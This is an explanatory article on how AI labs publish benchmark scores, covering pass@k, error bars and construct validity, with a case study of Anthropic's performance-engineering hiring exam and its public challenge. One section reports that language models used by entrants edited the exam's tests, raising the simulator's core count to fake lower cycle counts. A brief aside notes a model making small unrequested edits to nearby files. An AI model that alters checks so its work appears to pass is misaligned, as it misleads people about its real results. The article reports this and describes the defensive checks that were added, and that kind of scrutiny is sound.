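# How AI labs report capability milestones and benchmark results, and invite others to beat them

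## How labs publish capability results

AI companies usually announce a new model with evidence of what it can do, mostly benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 500 bugs in real software for a model to fix. The score is normally the percentage of tasks the model gets right. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) also publish comparisons with people and announce capability milestones, which are firsts such as beating every human candidate on an exam or solving an open problem in mathematics. Developers sometimes invite the public to beat a score.

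The most obvious reason labs publish capability results is to attract customers. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI printed praise from the legal-software company Harvey and the trading firm Jane Street beside its own claims about law and coding. Labs also publish results to compete with each other. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.2 less than a month after GPT-5.1, under growing pressure from Google and Anthropic, and claimed a substantial lead over every existing model. Investors and prospective employees read the results too. Developers also need them internally, to see whether a change in training helped and whether a model has become capable enough to be dangerous.

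### Where results appear and who measures them

Most readers first learn about a new model from its launch post, a web page announcing it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists solutions to two open problems in black hole physics among the achievements near the top, and gives the price two paragraphs later. A launch post usually has a comparison table, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model, and describes the test conditions in captions and footnotes.

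In a July 2024 essay, *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan criticized OpenAI's results table for GPT-4o, then a new model. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, when it reasoned step by step before answering. The rival models in the table had answered without step-by-step reasoning, and under their conditions GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI's caption disclosed the method used for GPT-4o but didn't mention that the other models had been tested differently.

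Labs publish more detail in the system card, a long technical document that reports capability and safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, about forty of them on capabilities. Scores also appear on leaderboards, the public rankings that many benchmark owners keep.

A first-party score is one a developer measures for its own model, and a third-party score is one measured by anyone else. One table can include both. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 itself, but the software company Cursor tested the model on its own coding benchmark, and competitors' scores generally came from their system cards or from leaderboards.

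Some evaluators neither build the models nor own most of the benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI runs several benchmarks with documented settings, repeats most of them (in some cases 16 times per model) and publishes logs of many of the models' answers. It also collects scores from elsewhere, and for those it relies on whoever ran the test. Epoch AI found that outside evaluators' biggest source of error is the online service through which they reach a model. Some services cut answers short or return nothing. These problems affect newer models most, and they can make an independent score too low for reasons that have little to do with the model.

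### From the task set to the headline

A benchmark score depends on many decisions, as one result in the Fable 5.1 system card shows. Anthropic reported that the model scored 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1, a benchmark of 70 tasks from scientific research. Scientists wrote and reviewed the tasks in a project led from Stanford.

Labs decide whether to use a benchmark's tasks unchanged. Here Anthropic did, but elsewhere in the same document it dropped 34 of the 200 tasks in a benchmark called ProgramBench because the original program itself did poorly on the hidden tests. It also had experts correct 31 of the 71 problems in a physics benchmark. Both changes seem sensible, but they mean the results are no longer directly comparable with scores on the original sets. A more serious defect is contamination, the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data.

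Scores can also differ between versions of the same model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. On a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%.

The model then needs a harness, the software that feeds it tasks, gives it tools and controls what information it keeps between steps. Epoch AI found that changing the harness could shift a coding score by more than ten points. Anthropic used its own product, Claude Code, in a stripped-down mode. It set reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, to the maximum.

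Fable 5.1 attempted each of the 70 tasks ten times, and hidden tests checked the files it produced. Automatic grading is inexpensive and repeatable, but it can pass wrong answers and fail right ones. On another coding benchmark, Anthropic found that the hidden tests rejected some valid solutions because the tests were written around one reference answer. Epoch AI recorded a model scoring 15% on a four-choice test, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, because it did not put its answers in the required form.

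The average over those 700 attempts was 52.6%. The summary table compares this with 29.0% for Claude Opus 5, 24.7% for Claude Fable 5 and 22.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-5.6 Sol score came from the public leaderboard, where the model ran in OpenAI's harness, so the row compares pairs of model and harness. The leaderboard also partly supports Anthropic's own measurements. It listed Opus 5 at 30.0% and Fable 5 at 21.4%, each from three attempts per task, which is close to Anthropic's results.

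Developers can choose which of dozens of benchmarks to report. Chan noted that OpenAI's post for GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 a little earlier. He suspected, but could not show, that GPT-4o did worse on the missing ones. A developer can also run one benchmark under several settings and publish only the best score. Readers cannot detect either practice from the published table alone.

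### One attempt or many

A language model's output is partly random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts.

A model's score can rise sharply when it gets more attempts at each problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested an early OpenAI programming model on 164 short problems. The model solved 28.8% of them with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred.

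To estimate pass@k, Chen and colleagues let the model make n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and count the c attempts that succeed. The chance that a random choice of k attempts contains at least one success is then

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Averaging this over all tasks gives the score. If a model succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10 at some task, its pass@1 there is 30%. For k = 5 there are 252 possible choices, of which 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%.

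Anthropic averaged the results of its ten attempts per task, which gives a steadier estimate of pass@1 than a single attempt would. If it had counted every task that Fable 5.1 solved at least once, it would have reported pass@10, which is never lower than pass@1 and is usually much higher.

Pass@k also assumes that someone can tell which attempt is correct. In the 2021 experiments, the tests identified it, and an improved version of the model solved 77.5% of the problems within a hundred attempts. When Chen and colleagues instead submitted the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, without looking at the tests, the figure fell to 44.5%, still above the 37.7% from a single attempt. Choosing one of several attempts to score is a form of parallel test-time compute. It is a legitimate way to use a model, but the score then reflects the selection method and the extra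 computation as well as the model, so it should be labelled as such when it appears beside a rival's pass@1.

A stricter measure is the share of tasks a model solves on every attempt. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested one small coding model that solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% on all five.

### How far chance can move a score

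Suppose a model solves 80% of 500 tasks. With a different 500 tasks of the same kind, the score would have come out somewhat higher or lower. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide written at Anthropic, treats the tasks as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. The standard error then measures how far a score typically lies from the one that the model would get on the whole pool. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, with one attempt each, it is

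√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the score as a fraction and n the number of tasks. Here p(1 − p) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Dividing by 500 gives 0.00032, and the square root of that is 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, in this case from about 76.5% to 83.5%.

The difference between two models' scores carries the uncertainty of both. If each model scores about 80% on its own separate draw of 500 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and the difference has a standard error of √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. A lead therefore has to reach roughly 5 points before chance is an unlikely explanation.

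Testing both models on the same tasks can narrow this considerably. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares the situation to two students. If one took this year's exam and the other last year's, the second may have done better only because last year's questions were easier. If both sat the same exam, that explanation disappears. In Miller's formula the standard error of the difference becomes

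√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores and r is the correlation between the models' results, task by task. When the models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, r is positive and the error shrinks. At r = 0.5 the 2.5 points in the example fall to 1.8. Wang, who compared a very large number of pairs of models, found this to be a fair rule of thumb on many benchmarks: the error of a difference is about as large as the error of one score. A lead of less than about 3.5 points on such a benchmark is then weak evidence that one model is better. An exact calculation needs the results on every task, and launch tables give only totals.

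Repeated attempts at the same task reduce the error in a benchmark score less than the same number of attempts at different tasks would. Treating Fable 5.1's 700 attempts on Terminal-Bench-Science as 700 separate tasks would give a standard error of 1.9 points. But Miller points out that ten attempts at one task are not independent evidence, and Anthropic put the error at 3.5 to 4.5 points, explaining that a given model solves most of these tasks either nearly always or hardly ever. Even with this larger error, Fable 5.1's lead of nearly 24 points over Opus 5 is far too large to be due to chance, though the 4-point gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5 could be. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks, Anthropic gave an error of only 1.6 to 2 points. That is almost exactly what the simple formula gives if every attempt counts as a separate task, so it probably understates how much the scores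 would change with a new set of tasks.

A model's score can change from run to run on the same tasks because its answers vary randomly. Bjarnason and colleagues ran twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling setting ten times each on the same 500 coding tasks. The gap between a combination's best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points, which could come from this variation alone if the scores are based on single runs.

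Miller calculated that, under plausible assumptions, a benchmark needs about 1,000 tasks to detect a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time. Several benchmarks in the Fable 5.1 system card have fewer than 100. Standard errors also don't account for faults that bias all the attempts in the same direction, such as a contaminated task set.

### Score, ability and job

A reader may conclude from a reported score of 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science that Fable 5.1 got this score, that it is good at scientific computing, or that it can do a research assistant's job. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

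A lab that reports a score is claiming that a particular run produced it, and others can test that claim by repeating the run under the same settings. Chan distrusted press releases but thought that specific claims like this are almost always correct. Two different scores for the same model can both be correct. Anthropic reported that its October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet model scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings, but said that evaluators often leave out the prompt and sampling settings that would show which ones differed.

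An ability is more general than a benchmark score and should also show up on tasks outside the benchmark. Psychologists use the term construct validity for whether a test measures what its makers intend, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies it to language models. Construct validity requires, among other things, that the tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability, and that scores agree with other tests of that ability but not with tests of unrelated ones. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to vocabulary. Words such as "reasoning" come from the assessment of people, where test designers have long-established standards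 for showing that a test measures what its name suggests. A model's test may resemble a human one, but that resemblance isn't enough to show that the model's score measures the same ability.

Doing a job requires still more, including reliability at an acceptable cost and speed. The coding model that solved 34.4% of its tasks on one attempt but only 15.5% on all five would be hard to rely on at work. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports an average of $26.54 and 44 minutes per task on the company's own index.

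Some benchmarks are designed to resemble real work more closely. FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, aims to measure whether a model's software repairs can go into a project without human editing. It therefore counts a repair as a failure if the model also changes files outside the task, even when those changes are correct. Anthropic found that more reasoning effort kept improving the correctness of Fable 5.1's repairs, but the model's overall score peaked at medium effort because at higher settings it more often made small unrequested changes, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring file.

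## A hiring exam used as a benchmark: Claude Opus 4.5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it compared the model with its own job applicants. The company tests new models on the difficult take-home exam it gives to prospective performance engineers, the programmers who make AI software run faster on its chips. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the launch post, reported that the model "scored higher than any human candidate ever" within the two-hour limit.

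Anthropic explained in a footnote that this result came from parallel test-time compute, in which the model makes several tries and the harness selects among them. It added that the model, working in Claude Code without a time limit, had matched the best candidate ever. The tie apparently didn't involve selection, and the main text of the launch post reports only the win.

### A simulated chip and a score in clock cycles

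Tristan Hume, a lead on Anthropic's performance optimization team, wrote the exam and described its history in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* in January 2026. In late 2023, the company was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus and had far more computing hardware than its few performance engineers could handle. Hume asked for applicants on Twitter. So many promising people applied that the usual interviews couldn't accommodate them all, so he spent two weeks designing a test to sort them.

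Applicants write code for an accelerator, a chip that does the parallel arithmetic of AI. This one resembles Google's TPUs but exists only as a Python simulator. Applicants receive a program that runs correctly but slowly, and they rewrite it to use fewer clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor. The score is the number of cycles, and lower is better.

The program sends a batch of numbers down a binary tree, in which each node leads to two others. Mintlify's *original performance takehome*, a guide to the code, breaks the work into four steps. For each number, the program visits a node and runs a hash function, a fixed procedure that scrambles bits. It then goes left or right depending on whether the result is even or odd, and returns to the top after passing the bottom. The standard test runs 256 numbers through 16 rounds of these steps, and Paradigm uses the same test in a public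 contest on the exam.

The slow version does one operation at a time. The chip can do many at once, but the programmer has to arrange that by hand. One instruction can act on eight numbers together, a technique called SIMD (single instruction, multiple data). The chip can also run several different instructions in one cycle if the programmer groups them so that none needs another's result, a design called VLIW (very long instruction word). The programmer also decides what to keep in a small, fast scratch memory, a job that ordinary processors do automatically.

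Hume avoided problems that depend on a single insight and made this one deep enough that even strong applicants would not finish it. Those choices also suit a benchmark. The simulator grades every solution automatically, and the score can keep improving where a percentage would stop at 100. But the benchmark has only one task, so the error formulas for benchmarks with hundreds of tasks don't help. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether a model is good at optimization in general or happens to suit this problem.

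### How Claude overtook the applicants

The first version, in use from early 2024, gave applicants four hours and required them to find a bug before starting on the optimization. Anthropic normally asks applicants to do take-home tests without AI, but it explicitly allowed AI tools for this one because engineers use them on the job. Hume expected a long problem would still leave people room to show their own skill.

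That held for about a year. By May 2025, according to Hume, more than half of the applicants would have scored better by handing the whole exam to Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4, which produced a faster program than almost all humans had managed in four hours. Earlier models had also solved one of Hume's live interview questions from 2023, with Claude 3 Opus solving the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the second.

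For version 2 of the take-home, Hume found the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and started applicants there. Their starting program took 18,532 cycles, about an eighth as many as the slowest baseline. Hume also added features to the chip and removed multicore programming, which Claude had already mastered. The time limit fell to two hours because applicants found it hard to set aside four, which was delaying hiring by weeks.

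Hume had therefore tuned Version 2 against Anthropic's best model of the time, and the test worked for several months. When Hume gave it to a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, the model got past the initial obstacles, made all the common small improvements and reached Anthropic's passing score in under an hour. It then stopped because it had concluded that the chip's memory could not deliver data any faster.

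### The apparent limit at 2,048 cycles

Hume writes that most people who take the exam reach the same conclusion, and simple arithmetic seems to support it. In every round, each of the 256 numbers is at a node whose value the program has to load from memory. Over 16 rounds, that is 16 × 256 = 4,096 loads. The chip can do two loads per cycle, so the loads alone take 2,048 cycles. Tejo gets the same figure in *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge* by counting 32 batches of eight numbers. SIMD doesn't help, because the numbers scatter across the tree and the values they need aren't adjacent in memory.

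The program cannot get below 2,048 cycles while it makes all those loads, however well a programmer schedules the other work. Claude Opus 4's best score after many hours was 2,164 cycles, just above that limit, which suggests that Opus 4 never found a way past it.

A program can get past this limit by making fewer loads. The top of the tree has only one node, so all 256 numbers need the same value and the program can load it once. The next two levels have two nodes and four. A program can keep all seven values in scratch memory and use arithmetic to pick the right one for each number. Tejo found ways to avoid the loads at these three levels. The numbers return to the top after reaching the bottom, so they pass through each of the three levels twice, which removes the loads from six of the 16 rounds. The other ten need 10 × 256 = 2,560 loads, or 1,280 cycles, so a score below 1,280 requires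 avoiding still more loads. Avoiding loads this way gives the arithmetic units more work, which a good solution has to fit into gaps in the schedule.

Opus 4.5 found this with a hint in the informal session. Hume told it what cycle count was possible, and the model then "thought for a while and found the trick". It went on to debug and tune its program, and after two hours it had matched the best score any human had achieved in that time.

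Hume gave the model only a number, without a method, but on a problem like this that is a big hint because it rules out the conclusion that had made the model stop. The session appears to be the one that Anthropic later listed at 1,790 cycles, under the label "casual Claude Code session". The list doesn't mention the hint, although Hume describes it earlier in the same article.

### One exam, six scores

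Anthropic released the exam to the public in January 2026 with a list of its models' scores. According to the instructions published with the code (Anthropic, 2026), every model started from version 2's 18,532-cycle program.

| Model and condition | Cycles | Speed-up over the starting program |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, many hours in the harness | 2,164 | 8.6 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual Claude Code session | 1,790 | 10.4 times |
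| Claude Opus 4.5, two hours in the harness | 1,579 | 11.7 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, many more than two hours in the harness | 1,548 | 12.0 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours in the harness | 1,487 | 12.5 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved harness | 1,363 | 13.6 times |

The harness is Anthropic's internal software for applying extra computation to a problem. Of these results, 1,579 cycles fits the launch claim best, because it is the one Opus 4.5 reached in the harness within two hours. The best human score in two hours was about 1,790 cycles, which Opus 4.5 beat by roughly 12%.

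The four Opus 4.5 scores differ by more than that. Going from the casual session to two hours in the harness saved 211 cycles, and another nine and a half hours saved 92. After the launch, Anthropic made what Hume calls a generic improvement to the harness, meaning one not specific to this exam, and the model's score fell by another 124 cycles to 1,363. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller and older model, also beat the two-hour Opus 4.5 score when it had much more time. Someone could make Sonnet 4.5 look like the better engineer by citing those two scores without the hours.

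### What selection among attempts adds

Suppose that a model has a probability p of reaching some target, say 1,600 cycles, in a single try. The chance that it misses in every one of N separate tries is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one try succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.2 and N = 10, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Allowing ten tries instead of one raises the chance of reaching the result from 20% to 89%, with no change to the model. Pass@k estimates this probability of at least one success from data. The values 0.2 and 10 are only an illustration. Anthropic did not publish the number of tries behind its launch claim or the distribution of single-try scores.

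The formula also shows that extra tries help little when p is close to zero, as it is if nearly every try ends at the false memory limit. At p = 0.001, ten tries succeed about 1% of the time. Telling the model that a much lower count is possible could then help more than a tenfold increase in computation. Hume does not say whether the harness runs included such a hint.

Selecting among several attempts also changes what "two hours" means. Ten two-hour attempts run in parallel finish in two hours but use twenty hours of model time, while an applicant has only two hours to work. Elapsed time may be the right measure for an employer who wants an answer by the end of the afternoon, but it is a poor measure of whether the model is as efficient or as capable as a person in a single sitting.

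As with pass@k, something has to recognise the best try, and on this exam that is easy. The simulator runs each program, the tests check its output, and the lowest cycle count wins. Applicants have the same simulator and can compare their own drafts in the same way, so Anthropic's selection did not depend on a hidden answer key. Here the method is fairer than it would be on a test where only the examiner knows which answer is right. (The checks do have to be ones that the model can't tamper with, since a program that cheats its way to a low count would also win the selection.)

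Many real tasks have no measure like the cycle count for choosing the best try. If someone picks one of the ten tries at random, the success rate falls back to 20%. If a reviewer finds a successful try half the time when there is one, the rate is about 45%. METR (2025), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used both automatic tests and manual review against a rubric to judge agents' work on 18 issues from two open-source software projects.

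Automatic scoring can also mark a good answer wrong. In its launch post, Anthropic describes a test in which Opus 4.5 played an airline's service agent. The airline's rules did not allow changes to a basic economy booking, so the expected answer was to refuse. Opus 4.5 noticed that the rules did allow an upgrade to a higher cabin, after which the customer could change the flights. The benchmark counted this as a failure. A harness that selected answers by that score would have discarded what Anthropic considered the better solution.

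### Job applicants as a human baseline

Most of the more than 1,000 people who had taken the exam by January 2026 probably did not take the two-hour version, though "any human candidate ever" suggests a comparison with all of them. Hume writes that about 1,000 people completed the take-home in the year and a half after its introduction in early 2024, and the two-hour version cannot have existed before May 2025. Anthropic hasn't said how many people took that version.

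The number of applicants matters because the best score from a few dozen people is much easier to beat than the best score from a thousand. A best-ever human score is selected from many attempts, each by a different person, so the formula above applies again, at least roughly. If one applicant in a hundred can reach a certain score, a group of 50 has a 39% chance of including someone who does, and a group of 500 has a chance of over 99%.

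The applicants' scores also don't measure human ability without AI. Applicants could use Claude, and the person with the best two-hour score relied heavily on a Claude 4 model while steering it. So the launch claim compares Opus 4.5 in a special harness with people working with earlier Claude models. This makes the result more impressive in one way, since Opus 4.5 beat a skilled engineer who had a good AI assistant, but the result doesn't show how far the model is ahead of an engineer working alone.

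The time limit favoured the model too. According to Hume, people typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem before they optimize anything, while Claude works fast. A real performance engineer learns a system once and can then work on it for months. Hume acknowledges that even the original four-hour limit was shorter than most real tasks, and chose it as a compromise between realism and the burden on applicants.

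With more time, people did much better. In the January 2026 article, Hume wrote that the best program submitted by a person was well ahead of Claude's best, no matter how much extra computation the model was given. In the instructions that came with the code, Anthropic said the best human performance was substantially better than every score on its list, including 1,363, but declined to say by how much. Yet two months before the article, Anthropic had reported in the launch footnote that Opus 4.5, without a time limit, matched the best candidate ever.

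Both statements can be true if "best-ever candidate" means the best within the exam's time limit. Many applicants kept working after their time was up because they enjoyed the problem, and some late submissions included small compilers that optimized the program automatically. In *Anthropic's original take home assignment open sourced*, a forum thread started by myahio, a former applicant reported reaching 1,112 cycles after about a week of evenings, mostly by hand and before the newest models existed. The applicant did not say which version of the exam this was, and Anthropic has not confirmed the score, but it would fit Hume's description.

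On that reading, the footnote compared a model with unlimited time to people with two hours. A more generous reading is that the footnote refers to the Claude Code session in which, according to Hume, the model tied the best human at the two-hour mark. In that case, "without a time limit" was inaccurate and understated the model's performance. Anthropic may also have left out solutions to the first version of the exam, because the chip was slightly different then. It is unclear from Hume's article and the launch post which explanation is correct.

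The evidence supports a narrower claim than the announcement made. In two hours, on the second version of one exam, Opus 4.5 with selection produced a faster program than any applicant had. The evidence for this is fairly good, though it all comes from Anthropic, which has published neither the applicants' scores nor the harness. The evidence does not show that Opus 4.5 was a better optimizer than everyone who had ever applied, and Anthropic's own account contradicts that claim.

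### What a hiring exam predicts about a model

The exam seems to have worked for human applicants. One applicant from the first batch scored far above the rest, and soon after joining found a workaround for a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Anthropic also felt able to hire several of the team's best engineers straight from undergraduate study because of their scores. This evidence is an employer's recollection. Hume gives no correlation between exam scores and later performance, and Anthropic could observe that performance only in the applicants it hired.

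Even a strong correlation among people would not carry over to a model. The exam score is useful to an employer mainly because a person who can learn an unfamiliar machine in an hour and make a program ten times faster on it has usually also spent years learning to find bugs and to tell when to distrust a result. A language model could learn the tested skill from training data without learning the others. This is again the problem of construct validity. TechTalks' *What to know about Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) raised a version of it in its launch coverage, cautioning about judging language models by tests designed for humans.

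Anthropic acknowledged in the launch post that the exam doesn't test collaboration, communication or the instincts that engineers develop over years. It still thought the result "raises questions about how AI will change engineering as a profession".

The system card that Anthropic published with the model includes more direct evidence. Anthropic surveyed 18 employees who used Opus 4.5 heavily in Claude Code about whether it could fully automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job at the company. None thought it could. Anthropic expected that the model would fail to investigate problems and work with colleagues as a junior researcher could, and that it would lose coherence over several weeks of work, though it thought that models with very good supporting software might not be far from the threshold. The survey was small, and "fully automate" is a demanding standard. Still,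 in the same month, Anthropic judged that the model could outscore all its applicants on the hiring exam but could not do a junior employee's job, a combination that would be very strange in a person.

The exam may have predicted a more modest change, in which the model took over much of the kind of work the exam tests and less of the work around it. Consistent with this, Hume writes that performance engineers at Anthropic still have plenty to do, but that their work has moved towards difficult debugging, system design, checking that systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. Hume finds these remaining tasks hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context.

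OpenAI had already found the same gap with its own interview questions. Its safety team used them to check whether models were becoming able to do AI research, which could speed up the development of more dangerous systems. For the *o3 and o4-mini system card*, from April 2025, OpenAI took 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems from its question bank for research engineer interviews. Both models got close to a perfect score on the coding problems, and OpenAI called the test saturated, meaning it could no longer separate one model from another.

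OpenAI did not conclude that the models could do the job. It pointed out that interview questions take about an hour, while real machine-learning research projects take between a month and more than a year. Other results in the same document support this distinction. When the models had to reproduce code changes made by OpenAI employees, o3 succeeded on 44% and o4-mini on 39%. On PaperBench, which asks a model to replicate published AI research from scratch, o3 scored 18% and o4-mini 24%. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* had reported a similar split in January 2025, when o3-mini was better at research engineering than earlier models but did poorly on tests closer to real research.

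OpenAI soon stopped using its interview questions as a benchmark. In August 2025, three months before Anthropic put its own hiring exam in a launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card left the questions out of its list of self-improvement tests. The list kept the code changes and PaperBench, and included 20 problems that had each taken an OpenAI team more than a day to solve. The best model scored 2% on those problems. Anthropic's exam had an open-ended score and still separated models when OpenAI's questions no longer could, but an open-ended score doesn't make an exam a better guide to how models handle work that lasts for months.

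### A less realistic replacement

With Opus 4.5 available, an applicant's best strategy on Anthropic's exam would be to let Claude do it. Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI assistance. Hume thought a ban would be hard to enforce, and wanted applicants to be able to distinguish themselves in the conditions they would meet at work. Others suggested requiring applicants to do substantially better than Claude Code alone. Hume worried that applicants would spend their two hours trying to understand what Claude had just done, and might do best by only watching.

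Hume based the first attempt at a new exam on a difficult problem from real work at Anthropic, which involved rearranging data on a TPU without causing memory conflicts. Opus 4.5 avoided the difficulty by rearranging the whole computation instead of the data, which Hume had not thought of. Hume changed the problem to block that solution, and the model found the best remaining one only when it had a larger reasoning budget. Hume later blamed the choice of topic, because engineers have struggled with such conflicts on many kinds of chip and Claude had probably seen a lot of their work in training.

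The exam that replaced version 2 consists of puzzles in the style of programming games by the studio Zachtronics. Applicants write programs in a tiny, heavily restricted instruction set and try to use as few instructions as possible. They get no debugging tools, so part of the test is whether they decide to build some. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle, which Hume rated medium-hard. Hume's colleagues confirmed that people less familiar with the puzzles could still outperform the model. Early scores correlated well with the quality of applicants' previous work.

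Hume regretted that the replacement exam is less realistic than the original, which worked because it resembled the job. The replacement works because its puzzles are unlike anything Claude is likely to have seen. It is also weak evidence of how people and models compare in general, because Hume designed it by looking for problems until Opus 4.5 failed at one.

Hume was curious how long the new test would last. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a later Claude model's score on it, so it is unknown whether the test still works. On the original exam, Paradigm lists a score of 999 cycles for Claude Fable 5 after a single four-hour run, which beats the 1,112 that the former applicant reported and is far better than any score Opus 4.5 achieved. Since Anthropic has never disclosed its best human score, outsiders can't tell whether people are still ahead.

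## Anthropic's open challenge to beat its model's score

When Anthropic published its hiring exam in January 2026, it invited anyone to beat Claude Opus 4.5 with unlimited time. People who got below 1,487 cycles, the model's best score at launch, could email the company their code and a résumé. Anthropic kept the best human score secret and printed three question marks in its place.

Opus 4.5 had since improved to 1,363 cycles, so an entrant who reached 1,400 could write to Anthropic about a job without having beaten the model's best score. Anthropic added that new models might change what it found impressive.

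### Two starting points

Entrants began with the slowest version of the program, which takes 147,734 cycles, while Anthropic's models had begun with the 18,532-cycle version. Hume considers the final counts comparable because the public version and the two-hour exam have the same instruction set and both use only one processor core. That seems right for finished programs, since a program's cycle count doesn't depend on the code its author started from.

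The starting point does matter for claims about how much a model improved the program. *Anthropic's Kernel Optimization Challenge, Part 1*, Baidya's tutorial for newcomers, credited Claude with a 108-fold improvement (147,734 divided by 1,363). But Claude started with code that was already eight times faster, so its own improvement was 13.6-fold. The faster code probably also showed the models some techniques that entrants had to work out for themselves. An entrant with unlimited time can make up for that, but comparing an entrant's first two hours with the model's would be unfair.

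### Invalid entries on the first day

On the first day, Anthropic received programs that seemed to take fewer than 1,300 cycles, which would have beaten every Claude score. None was valid, because in each case a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. Anthropic did not say how many such entries it received, or whether anyone had sent a valid one between 1,300 and 1,487 cycles.

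It did describe how this can happen. The simulator's code supports several cores, but Anthropic deliberately set the number to one. A model reads the code, finds this support and rewrites the program to divide the work among cores, but the program gets no faster. The model looks for the reason, finds the line that sets the number of cores to one, treats it as a bug and raises the number. The cycle count then falls because several cores work during every cycle. With four cores and a perfect division of work, for example, a program that needs 4,000 cycles would appear to need about 1,000, although it is no better on the machine that the exam specifies.

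Each step in this example looks like ordinary debugging, and an entrant who checked only the final count could have submitted the result in good faith. On 21 January, Anthropic added a warning and asked entrants to run two commands before submitting. The first compares the tests folder with the original and should show no differences. The second runs the official tests and prints the cycle count to report. Entrants also had to say they had run both commands, and Anthropic advised anyone using an AI agent to tell it not to change the tests.

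Earlier that afternoon, Anthropic had also replaced a symbolic link (a file that only points to another file) in the tests folder with a real copy of the simulator. The link probably pointed to the simulator that entrants could edit. If so, raising the number of cores there would also have changed the tests, and the comparison of folders would not have detected the change.

Even with these changes, entrants checked their own work on their own computers. The programmer corsix, in *Anthropics Compiler Challenge*, thought the tests were easy to cheat but that a person reviewing the code would easily spot the cheating. Anthropic could review the code because it asked for it, but readers who saw only a score on social media had no code to review.

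### How people got below 1,487 cycles

Valid scores below 1,300 followed. In *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome*, sambhavg (2026) reported 1,218 cycles on 9 February and described every stage of the work. sambhavg wrote a small compiler that works out which operations depend on the results of others and packs as many as possible into each cycle, rather than arranging instructions by hand. Its first version scored 2,107 cycles, just above the apparent limit of 2,048.

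sambhavg then removed the loads at the top four levels of the tree, one level at a time, and the count fell to 1,860, 1,722, 1,655 and 1,620. The 1,620-cycle program could not actually run, because it needed at least 1,900 registers, the places where the chip holds intermediate values, and the machine has 1,536. Taking each batch of numbers through all its rounds before starting the next in the list of operations solved the problem and lowered the count to 1,548, which sambhavg called a lucky coincidence. The largest of the later gains came from spare capacity. The chip has six units that each work on eight numbers at once and 12 that work on single numbers, and the second group had been mostly idle. Giving it some of the work took the count from 1,498 to 1,240.

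sambhavg also estimated how much further this approach could go. Each number needs about 16 arithmetic operations per round, so 256 numbers and 16 rounds need 16 × 256 × 16 = 65,536 operations. The chip can do 60 per cycle, which gives a minimum of about 1,092 cycles. A programmer can get below this limit too, by simplifying the arithmetic.

corsix explained why even a count under 1,000 was possible. The 4,096 loads come in 512 groups of eight, and a program can profitably replace more than 280 of those groups by choosing among tree values that it already holds. If it replaces 280, the other 232 need 232 × 8 = 1,856 loads. At two loads per cycle, that takes 928 cycles. The replacements put more work on other parts of the chip, so the programmer has to keep all of them busy, in the right proportions, in nearly every cycle.

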